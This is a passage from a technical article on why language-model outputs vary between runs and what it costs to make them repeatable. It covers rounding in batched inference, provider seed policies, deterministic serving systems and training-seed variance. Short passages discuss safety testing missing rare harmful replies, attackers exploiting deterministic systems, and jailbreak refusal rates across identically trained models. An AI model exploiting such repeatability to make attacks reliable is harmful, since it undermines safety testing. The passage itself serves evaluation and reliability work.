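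The paper by Yuan and colleagues contains the exact passage that He quotes as an example of the older belief. Their measurements don't depend on that belief, because they changed the batch size and hardware and recorded the results.

In August 2023, the developer Sherman Chann offered a different explanation, based on the design of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Chann believed GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. If each expert can take only a limited number of tokens per batch, and a batch includes tokens from different users, someone else's request can change which experts process yours. Chann's evidence was that GPT-4's answers varied much more than those of most other OpenAI models. A user in another OpenAI forum thread, *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is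 set to 0*, listed this and the order of summation as the two most plausible theories.

Chann was right to look at the other requests in the batch. But Qwen3-235B is also a mixture-of-experts model, and its answers became identical once the sums no longer depended on the batch. Routing tokens to experts therefore doesn't by itself make answers vary. Competition between tokens for places in the experts may still have made GPT-4's answers vary, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how OpenAI ran it.

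### How far answers and scores vary

Yuan and colleagues measured what these differences do to test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. One of the tests was AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics. These are the results for a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, and for an ordinary one:

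| Model and format | Standard deviation of AIME'24 score | Standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, BF16 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| The same, FP16 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens |
| The same, FP32 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, BF16 | 1.71 points | 211 tokens |

The 9.15 points are a standard deviation, so the best and worst configurations differed by more than that. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.33 points, so the deviation equals nearly three problems. A researcher who ran the test once could easily mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in the model.

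Scores varied less on tests with more problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same reasoning model's score had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in BF16, although its responses diverged on 99.6% of the problems. Different responses often end in the same answer, and over hundreds of problems the gains and losses partly cancel out.

FP32 greatly reduced the variation but did not always remove it. On the hardest set of programming problems, the two reasoning models' outputs still diverged on 24% and 30% of the problems. The spread also combines the effects of batch size, number of chips and type of chip, so it is a better guide to what researchers can expect when they repeat a test on other equipment than to what one customer of one server will see.

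Yuan and colleagues also show the token probabilities at a point where two answers diverged. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the two logits, since 49.75/43.91 is about e^0.125. That is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. The other tokens listed kept almost the same proportions to "have" in both runs. So the logit of "know" seems to have moved by the smallest step BF16 allows in that range, which turned a lead of almost six percentage points into a tie.

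In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary when a model is given the same question repeatedly. They ran each of ten exam questions 50 times, in batches of 2 to 16 with other questions, on four models and four types of chip. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step and stopped comparing once any of the texts diverged. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

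The 90% figure is less reassuring than it seems, because most of the ten tokens at each step have probabilities close to zero, which barely change when their logits do. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied substantially. The logits varied by similar amounts across all probabilities, but converting them to probabilities produces smaller changes near 0 and 1. If a token has probability p and its logit changes by a small amount d, its probability changes by about p(1 − p)d. With d = 0.125, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 3 percentage points and a probability of 0.99 by about 0.1.

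The variation was about the same for all four types of chip, and for models with 270 million to 12 billion weights. So if one model's answers vary more than another's, it probably has more close choices or writes longer answers. Fu and colleagues suggest that recording the probabilities in a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive an answer is. This would take much less computation than hundreds of repeats, but they have not yet tested how well it works.

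Rounding can also change answers sampled with a fixed seed, even when the top two tokens aren't close in probability. The toy network described earlier gives token "1" if the random draw is below 0.818. If rounding moves that cutoff to 0.820, a draw of 0.819 gives "1" instead of another token.

It isn't clear whether large or small batches give more consistent answers. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, and Yuan and colleagues found less. They compared different things, since Yuan's team varied the type and number of chips at each batch size and Fu's team used a single chip at a time.

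### What providers promise

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not promise identical answers. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to customers who fix the seed and keep all other settings the same. In its guide to the seed setting, OpenAI says the configuration identified by the fingerprint may change a few times a year, and attributes the remaining differences to "the inherent non-determinism of our models". If He is right, the differences come from how a company runs its models, not from the models themselves.

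OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed setting. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reported that the company had marked it as deprecated in one of its interfaces and left it out of another, called Responses.

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes answers at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic" and says that setting a seed makes answers repeatable only on a best-effort basis. Anthropic warns in its technical reference that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature zero. Cohere goes further than either, promising that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, although updates to the model may invalidate the seed. Customers can test this by repeating a request with the same seed and comparing the answers.

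### Running the test

A useful test has to separate the possible sources of variation and run often enough to catch rare ones.

1. Record everything on the earlier list of what to hold fixed that you can see or set, along with the time and any fingerprint. Set each option explicitly, because defaults change. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that doesn't specify how much effort the model should make now runs at medium, where Claude Opus 5 used high.
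2. Turn off sampling, and check that the service has really done so. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the service ignores the temperature setting for that model. Someone who set it to zero would still be testing sampled answers and might blame rounding for the differences.
3. Repeat the request under different loads. On your own computer, run it alone first, then in batches of several sizes. With a commercial service, spread the repeats over busy and quiet hours.
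4. Compare the answers token by token. Note where they first differ and, if the service reports probabilities, how close the top two tokens were at that point.
5. Compare the results that matter separately, such as the final answer or the action taken, since many differences in wording are harmless.

The number of repeats needed depends on the rarity of the difference the tester wants to detect. If a fraction p of answers takes the rarer path at a fork, n independent repeats all take the common path with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At the Feynman fork p was 8/1,000, so ten repeats all take the common path with probability 0.992¹⁰, or about 92%. A tester needs 373 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing both paths.

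| Share taking the rarer path | Chance that ten repeats all agree | Repeats for a 95% chance of seeing both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.8% (Feynman fork) | 92% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Identical answers therefore only put an upper limit on how often answers differ. After n identical answers, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/n of answers differ, or 3% for 100 answers. This approximation is poor for small n. After ten identical answers, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

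The test result depends heavily on the length of the answers. The 92% chance that ten answers all agree applies if the tester stops just after the fork, at token 103. Over the full 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different texts, and the most common made up only 78 in 1,000 answers, so the chance that ten all agree is less than one in a billion. A tester who asks for one-word answers may therefore conclude that a service is repeatable even though its long answers hardly ever match.

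The calculation also assumes that the repeats are independent and cover the server loads that matter. Four hundred requests sent to an idle server at night may all run in batches of the same size and get the same answer, so twenty requests at different batch sizes could reveal more.

### Telling rounding from other causes

When two answers to the same request differ, the best clue to the cause is the probabilities of the tokens where they first differ. Rounding can swap the order of two tokens with similar scores, but it can't plausibly put a token with a probability of 0.1% ahead of one with 95%. If greedy decoding appears to have chosen the 0.1% token, something other than rounding is wrong.

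| Cause | Typical pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Answers part at near ties, and the same few alternatives keep returning | Run the request alone, then in batches of different sizes |
| Sampling still on | Unlikely tokens appear about as often as their probabilities predict | Confirm that the service accepts the temperature setting |
| Silent update | Answers to many prompts change from a certain date | Rerun a fixed set of prompts every day and compare fingerprints |
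| Changed prompt | The model receives different tokens, even if the user typed the same text | Log the complete input and compare the token count that the service reports |
| Hardware fault | Odd results come from one machine | Repeat the same calculation on another machine of the same type |
| Serving bug | Clearly wrong tokens appear, or only some users get worse answers | Compare with a slower, simpler program running the same weights |

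Real faults can overlap and be hard to recognise. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. Testing from a single account could therefore have missed the bug.

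The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question. These errors don't resemble rounding errors, but a tester who saw only the probabilities might still have been misled, because the bug had corrupted them too.

The third was much harder to tell from rounding. The program found the most likely tokens with a faster, approximate method. A fault in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault changed depending on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. So if a model's answer changes with batch size, rounding is not necessarily the cause.

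Rounding had contributed to a related problem in December 2024, when the program sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. Parts of the calculation ran in BF16 and others in FP32, so they could give different tokens the highest probability. Anthropic's workaround unintentionally hid the compiler fault until engineers removed the workaround in August 2025.

Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model can write a wrong token, correct itself and still pass the test, so a steady score is poor evidence that a service is working properly. Comparing the tokens themselves can catch such a fault much earlier.

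## Making answers repeat, and what it costs

The simplest way to make a language model repeat its answers is to run one request at a time, so that no other request can change the order of addition. This leaves most of the server's chip idle, and it sometimes fails anyway. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia H100 chip with one prompt, no other requests and no sampling, and repeated runs still gave two or three different texts. At step 280, one logit had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest step BF16 allows in that range, and two tokens swapped places in the ranking. The variation disappeared when they switched off one ready-made attention routine. The same program on the same chip therefore doesn't always give the same logits, so a setup is worth testing with a single request before attributing variation to batching.

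The other remedies keep batching, because a busy server would be far too slow without it.

### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines rewrote the routines that do the arithmetic so that they add each request's numbers in the same order at any batch size. Only matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation (which rescales each token's numbers by their typical size) needed this change, because only these operations add up long lists of numbers.

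In normalisation, one core does the whole sum for a token, even when the batch is small and other cores are idle. For matrix multiplication, the programmers divided up the work the same way for every batch size, which made it about 20% slower than Nvidia's routine.

Attention is harder to make repeatable. When a model writes one token at a time, the cores often have to share the sum over the earlier tokens to keep the chip busy. The usual method is to work out how many cores are needed and divide the entries evenly among them, so with 1,000 entries, four cores get 250 each. But the number of cores, and so the split, depends on how busy the server is.

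Always splitting the sum among four cores wouldn't solve the problem, because a server sometimes processes several tokens of a text together. If it processes token 1,000 with the 200 tokens after it, there are 1,200 entries and each core gets 300. The sum for token 1,000 is then split into groups of 300, 300, 300 and 100, instead of four groups of 250. Thinking Machines therefore fixed the size of the groups and let their number vary. With a size of 256, the groups for token 1,000 are 256, 256, 256 and 232, whether or not the server processes later tokens with it.

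These routines, which made all 1,000 Feynman answers identical, also slow the model down. Thinking Machines measured this by having Qwen3-8B write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one chip. This took 26 seconds with the standard version of vLLM, another program for running language models, and 55 seconds with the deterministic version. A better attention routine cut the deterministic version's time to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard version took.

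Both vLLM and SGLang now offer deterministic modes based on this idea, and DeepSeek has built such routines into its training software. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that SGLang's mode reduced tokens processed per second by 24% to 36%. The mode also applies to the whole batch. In one test, a server generated a total of 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests and 931 for eleven. When the eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, all eleven had to use the slower routines, and the total fell to about 415.

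### Do the deterministic modes work?

Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two attention routines, FlashAttention 3 and Triton. They compared complete sets of logits, bit for bit, in four situations:

- the same prompt alone and in batches of different sizes
- a prompt processed whole and in chunks
- an answer written token by token and the same answer read back in as part of a prompt
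- a prompt processed with and without stored results from earlier requests

On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four settings matched in all 784 comparisons. The fourth, SGLang with Triton, matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between writing and reading, and in 13 of the 14 comparisons with stored results. On Google's Gemma3-4B, all four settings failed in every situation. The table gives the number of matches for Gemma3-4B. Its last row shows Vosti, the program that Qin and colleagues wrote.

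| Program and attention routine | Batch size | Chunks | Writing and reading | Stored results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

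Some of the mismatches come from how Gemma limits attention in certain layers to a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses a length limit for the whole batch to determine whether it has to apply the window, and the result also affects how it divides up the sums. One user's long text can therefore change the rounding for another user's short text in the same batch.

The test is strict, because a difference in the last bit of one logit counts as a mismatch even if every token stays the same. Qin and colleagues add that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug for the mode's intended use. But success with one model is weak evidence that the mode will work with another, so anyone who relies on a mode called "deterministic" should test it with their own model.

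One part of Vosti's two-part proof covers the program that schedules requests and stores results. It shows that every stored result equals what the model would calculate from scratch for the same tokens. This is true at the start, when nothing is stored, and each step of the program keeps it true. So it stays true however many requests the program handles, and each request's logits depend only on its own text.

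The other part covers the routines on the chip. An automatic checker shows that each routine performs the same operations in the same order for a token, whether the token is in a batch or alone. In tests on seven Llama and Gemma models, all 5,488 comparisons matched.

The proof assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly and that the two parts of the proof fit together. A proof like this would therefore not have ruled out the compiler fault that made some of Claude's answers depend on batch size in 2025. Vosti also runs on only one chip, and its roughly 14,000 lines of scheduling and model code needed almost 65,000 lines of proof. It generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but more slowly than SGLang's.

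### Keeping the fast routines

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *DETENT* that many fast routines are already batch-invariant. The batch still affects the result because the program chooses a routine and its settings based on the batch.

Their system, Detent, holds a few of the values behind these choices constant. For the attention routine of Llama-3.1-70B, the selection process involves 8,076 values and ends in 26 choices, only three of which depend on the batch. A solver looks for the smallest set of values that, when held constant, keeps the batch from affecting any choice. A second program then measures which constants are fastest for the expected traffic.

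With constants tuned for each load, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard programs, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. The gaps were widest on servers that received requests faster than the deterministic mode could process them. Xin and colleagues retested two cases with each system kept within its own capacity, and the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

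The drawback is that the constants suit only one kind of traffic. When a server tuned for chats was given long scientific papers, Qwen3-30B-A3B took 4.17 times as long per token as it did with suitable constants, and the typical wait for the first token rose from about a quarter of a second to almost five seconds. Operators can retune the constants, but this can change the rounding, so earlier answers may not repeat.

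Another way to keep the fast routines is to keep the batch size constant. Most of these routines give a token the same result anywhere in the batch if the batch size doesn't change. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this property. It processes each prompt by itself, then generates the answers in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. It also ties each random number generator to a request instead of a place in the batch, so a sampled answer doesn't change when the request moves.

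CoRun generated 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's deterministic mode. It does best when the batch is nearly full. With only one active request, it was slower than that mode once the batch had more than 64 places, because almost all the work went into dummy tokens. In a test of 32 prompts on each of three models, each prompt produced the same answer and token probabilities whether it ran alone or in a batch of 32. The matching probabilities and a mathematical argument for the method are better evidence than the matching texts, because the answers were at most eight tokens long and the Feynman answers didn't differ until token 103.

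BlockLock, the system by Qi and colleagues, works with smaller groups of requests. It pads the prompts in a group to a standard width and keeps the number of requests constant, so the other requests can change without affecting the one it protects. The researchers ran each protected request ten times alongside different requests and compared every pair of runs. The texts matched in all pairs with BlockLock and in 52.59% of pairs with ordinary padding. In groups of four, BlockLock took 5.4% to 6.9% longer than standard vLLM and less than half as long as vLLM's deterministic mode. The tests did not include mixture-of-experts models.

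### Checking the answer while writing it

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, lets rounding differences happen and then corrects them. In their trial with 350 requests, answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before differing, so most tokens from a fast, variable calculation are already right.

Suppose the server has confirmed one token and written three more with its usual fast routines. It then runs a checking pass over all four at once, always in a batch of the same shape, which is much more efficient than writing them one by one. If the check produces the same three tokens, the server accepts them and a fourth from the check. If the check produces a different token for the second of the three, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the check's version and discards the third. Every check confirms at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. The server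 also replaces its stored results with those from the check, because any small differences between them could change a later token, even if the current tokens match.

Customers can mark the requests that need repeatable answers, and the others run at nearly full speed. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode.

How much work the server discards depends heavily on the model and on how many tokens it checks at a time, because a mismatch can make it discard all the later tokens in that stretch. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Gond and colleagues found that the server recomputed at most 10.97% of tokens in throughput tests that checked 64 at a time, and 46.41% in a separate test that checked 256 at a time. Zhao and colleagues checked 64 at a time and found that the check rejected 17.94% of tokens on Qwen3-8B and 45.41% on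 Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that a tiny difference can send a token to other experts, which then do a different calculation. When Xin and colleagues marked every request as needing a repeatable answer, LLM-42 took about four to five times as long as Detent. LLM-42 makes most sense on a service where few requests need repeatable answers.

### More precise arithmetic

Running a model in FP32 instead of BF16 makes swaps between tokens rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and according to Yuan and colleagues, it doubles the memory and time needed. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32. On the 500 mathematics problems described earlier, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with LayerCast, compared with 2.2% in full FP32 and almost all in BF16.

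LayerCast doesn't guarantee identical results, but its figures include runs on different types and numbers of chips. The other remedies guarantee identical results only on the same type and number of chips with the same software, so they are little help to another researcher with different equipment.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Source | What repeats | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant routines | Thinking Machines | Every request, if the routines are invariant for that model | 42 seconds instead of 26 in an early test |
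| The same with a proof | Qin and colleagues | Every request, on one chip | Slower than SGLang's deterministic mode |
| Constant choice of routines | Xin and colleagues | Every request, until the operator retunes | 4% to 17% more time per token |
| Constant batch size | Zhao and colleagues | Every request | Wasteful when few requests are active |
| Constant group size and prompt width | Qi and colleagues | Protected requests | 5.4% to 6.9% more time in groups of four |
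| Check and roll back | Gond and colleagues | Marked requests | Grows with the share of marked requests |
| 32-bit arithmetic | Yuan and colleagues | Most answers, even on other chips | Up to twice the memory and time |

Speed rarely matters in debugging, so a programmer can run one request at a time, or turn on a deterministic mode after checking that it works for the model. If the fault appears only in large batches, running the request alone may hide it, so the deterministic mode is the better choice.

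CoRun and Detent suit evaluations, which usually involve thousands of simultaneous requests whose answers should all repeat. When Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, using standard SGLang, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. If other laboratories need to repeat the evaluation on their own chips, 32-bit arithmetic is more useful.

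An auditor may want to rerun a request to check that a company's model gave a certain answer. This works only if the company originally answered using a repeatable method and recorded the settings. LLM-42 would be enough if the company knows in advance which requests an auditor might check. Otherwise, it needs a method that covers all requests, such as Detent.

Ordinary chat seldom needs repeatable answers, since few people ask the same question twice and compare the wording. The choice is harder for agents. When Qi and colleagues varied the batch for 188 requests that needed a tool, the model made a different tool call in two of them. Whether preventing such changes justifies 4% to 17% more time per token depends on what the tools can do.

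None of these remedies makes an answer correct. On the school mathematics problems, SGLang's deterministic mode produced exactly the same text at every load, but its accuracy was 93.63%, so it repeated the same 84 wrong answers each time. The guarantee also covers only identical prompts, and changing one word can still change the answer. Getting the same output every time also doesn't explain why the model produced it.

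### Does repeatability hide what a model can do?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that deterministic answers should not be the norm. They point out that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers. A tester who sees only one answer per question may miss correct solutions that the model finds only on some attempts, and harmful replies that it gives only rarely.

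The study tested 17 models on four language tasks, using both original and reworded questions. The deterministic condition used one answer with greedy decoding, and the other used a majority vote among ten sampled answers. The study divided accuracy on the reworded questions by accuracy on the originals, so a ratio of 1 means that rewording did not change accuracy. For Claude, the ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with the vote.

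But this compares one answer with ten, so some of the gain may come from voting. It also equates greedy decoding with repeatability, but sampling with a fixed seed is repeatable too. With the toy network described earlier, greedy decoding gives token "1" every time, although "2" has a probability of 0.182. Twenty different seeds would produce "2" three or four times on average, and reusing a seed would give the same token again. The tester could therefore see the range of answers and still repeat any one of them.

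This also works with real models. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers to mathematics problems at temperature 1, and Detent reproduced every one to the last bit in different batches. But in SGLang's deterministic mode, answers sampled with a fixed seed changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used a different method of choosing tokens.

Random rounding can't replace sampling either, because it changes which token is chosen only when the top candidates are nearly tied. In the toy network, token "2" would never appear, however busy the server was. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish this numerical noise from deliberate sampling, and accept that deterministic modes are essential for debugging and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything.

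Their warning about safety tests is sound for greedy decoding. If a model gives a harmful reply to 1% of sampled requests, a tester who repeats the greedy answer a thousand times may never see one. A tester who samples with 299 different seeds has a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and on a repeatable server can then reproduce that reply and study it. Joshi and colleagues point out that attackers also benefit, because an attack that works once on a deterministic system will work every time. A service can avoid this by choosing a new seed for each request and keeping the seeds in a private log.

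## Whether repeating the training gives the same network

Training, the process that produces a network's weights, has its own inputs and rounding, separate from those of the server that later runs the network. A company could therefore have a server that repeats every answer to the last bit and still be unable to train the same model twice.

Training usually starts from random weights. The program runs a batch of examples through the network and calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works back through the layers to find how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. This calculation, called the backward pass, produces the gradient, which has one number per weight. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch.

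Suppose a network has a single weight and always outputs its value. The target output is 2 for example A and 0 for example B, and each training step moves the weight halfway to the target. If the weight starts at 0, training on A moves it to 1, and then training on B moves it to 0.5. In the reverse order, B leaves it at 0 and then A moves it to 1. If the weight starts at 1, training on A and then B gives 0.75. The final weight depends on the starting weight and the order of the examples, but once those are fixed, only one result is possible.

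Farid calls training deterministic if every step uses all the examples, and random if each step uses a randomly drawn batch. In practice, a pseudo-random generator draws the batches, so we can count its seed as an input, as with sampling. The seeds, the data, the network's design and settings such as the step size then determine the weights, provided that the arithmetic gives the same results on every run.

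### What differs between two runs

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list most of the sources of variation in this table:

| Source | Does a seed fix it? |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Yes |
| Order of the examples | Yes |
| Random changes to the examples, such as flipping a picture | Yes |
| Random operations inside the network, such as switching off some units during training | Yes |
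| Order of addition in the backward pass | No, it takes different routines |
| Number of machines | No, the number has to stay the same |
| Type of chip and software version | No, these have to stay the same too |

Unlike the forward pass, the backward pass often contains races between cores. In attention, many later tokens draw on the same earlier token, so many cores contribute to that token's gradient. A common routine adds their contributions in the order the cores finish. According to Thinking Machines, another widely used version avoids these races but needs 40% more arithmetic.

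The number of machines affects how the program splits up its sums, and it can also affect the random numbers. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) trained a model to describe measurements over time, and seeded each parallel process with 42 plus the process's number. A rerun with more processes would therefore add new sequences of random numbers. The researchers restored the state of every random number generator when they resumed an interrupted run, but they did not require deterministic routines. They warn that a new run on another system may not produce identical weights.

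### One changed bit

To measure how much each source of variation matters, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks in which only that source varied. Each network was a 14-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

They then trained 100 networks that differed in a single bit. In each one, they picked a starting weight at random and moved it to the next number that the 32-bit format can hold, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

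| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy | Test pictures on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Order of the examples | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Rounding in the chip's software library | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |

Changing one bit produced about as much variation as all the other sources combined. In two runs that Summers and Dinneen tracked, the accuracies were 25.74% and 25.56% after one pass through the training data, and 41.27% and 30.85% after three. Both networks eventually reached about 90%.

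Fixing every seed therefore removes almost none of the variation if the library can still add numbers in any order. In one test, a single operation in the library varied by only 0.003%. Turning the variation off made the library about 15% slower.

Training can turn a tiny difference in starting weights into a large one, even in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network multiplies its weights a and b to get its output, and the output should be 1. The loss is (ab − 1)²/2, so each step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.1 × b(1 − ab) to a, and 0.1 × a(1 − ab) to b. If both weights start at 0.001, they grow by about 10% per step at first and end up at 1. If they start at −0.001 instead, they end up at −1, so a starting difference of 0.002 in each weight grows to 2.

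Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit in linear models, which have no hidden layer, did not alter any test predictions. With one hidden layer that connected every input to every unit, the standard deviation of accuracy was already 0.28 points.

The result also held for ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures, and for a small language model. It was weaker for handwritten digits, where changing one bit made two networks disagree on 0.30% of the pictures, compared with 0.56% when all sources of variation were combined. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, replicated the one-bit experiment but found that the result depends on how long training lasts. Zhuang and colleagues, in a paper first released in 2021, studied the variation that comes from software and chips, which they called tooling.

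### When a small change matters

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked for when during training a small change stops mattering. They trained an image classifier to a chosen point, copied it and changed the copy's weights slightly. Then they trained both to the end with the same batches and deterministic arithmetic.

To compare the two networks, they mixed the networks' weights in different proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. If the mixtures work as well as the originals, both networks lie in the same valley of the loss. If the loss rises between the networks, there is a barrier. In the two-weight example, mixing (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally gives (0, 0), which outputs 0 instead of 1, so there is a barrier even though both original networks give the right output.

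Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. Small changes made 0.5% of the way through had much less effect, and halfway through, only changes as large as 10% of the scale of the starting weights left any barrier. Using wider networks with fewer layers made training more stable, as did beginning with smaller steps, but combining the two did not remove the barrier for changes at the start.

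Two networks can also have different weights because the same units are in a different order. Kwok and colleagues rearranged one network's units to match the other's as closely as they could, and the barriers did not shrink, so the two runs had probably learned different functions.

They call the early phase of training chaotic, but the distance between the two sets of weights did not grow exponentially, as a positive Lyapunov exponent would require.

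Summers and Dinneen had reached a different conclusion about timing. They ran the first 50 of 500 passes identically, then let one source vary, and the final accuracies were nearly as spread out as when it varied from the start. But they let the source vary until the end, while Kwok and colleagues made only one small change. Summers and Dinneen also measured accuracy, and networks in the same valley can still give different answers to individual questions. So an identical start doesn't guarantee the same network if the later steps vary.

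Developers often fine-tune an existing model, meaning they continue training it instead of starting from random weights. Kwok and colleagues found fine-tuning far more stable than starting from random weights, but training the existing model for longer beforehand didn't always help. They took versions of the language model MultiBERT saved at three stages of its training and fine-tuned each on five tasks. On two of them, the last version produced the largest barriers. They suspect that the model had adapted too closely to its original training data.

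### Different answers, similar averages

Two of the networks in the one-bit experiment disagreed on a tenth of the pictures, yet their accuracies typically differed by a fraction of a percentage point. This can happen if, for example, 2,140 of the 10,000 test pictures are toss-ups that each network gets right half the time, and all the networks agree on the rest. Two networks would then differ on half of the toss-ups, which is 1,070 pictures or 10.7%. But the number of toss-ups that a network gets right would vary like the number of heads in 2,140 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √2,140/2, or about 23 pictures, which is 0.23 percentage points of accuracy.

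Jordan trained the same kind of classifier 60,000 times to test whether its errors on different pictures are independent. One picture was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If the errors are independent, both should be classified correctly in 21.97% of the runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. For the whole test set, independence predicted a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 percentage points, and Jordan measured 0.149.

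If errors are independent, choosing the seed with the best test score does little to improve accuracy on new pictures. Jordan's best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart on the test set, but when Jordan split the test pictures into two halves, the best quarter of the networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the variance of true accuracy (accuracy over all pictures of this kind) was 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set. The standard deviation of true accuracy is therefore about 0.03 points.

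Repeating the training therefore changes the weights most, individual answers considerably, and average accuracy hardly at all. But Jordan found that short training runs produced networks that truly differed in quality, as did fine-tuning BERT-Large, an early language model. Accuracy also varied more when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

### Seeds and the behaviour of language models

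Repeating the training of a language model costs much more, so the evidence comes from smaller models and fewer runs. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds for each size. Training mostly took the same course across seeds, although some runs were outliers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. Early in training, the models quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, and the largest did so fastest, but the smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry most of the content.

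Training again with the same seed makes a model's behaviour only slightly more repeatable. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models refused individual prompts. The correlation in refusal rates was 0.844 between repeated runs from one seed, 0.814 between runs from different seeds, and 0.985 between models built on a single run.

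Some behaviours vary much less between training runs than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. All three models always reasoned in Greek, but the share of answers missing the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

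Differences between training runs matter when comparing two training recipes. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra stage of training on a model with three billion weights. For each category of practical tasks, the effect went in the same direction with all three seeds. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher who used only one seed could have reported a loss or a gain.

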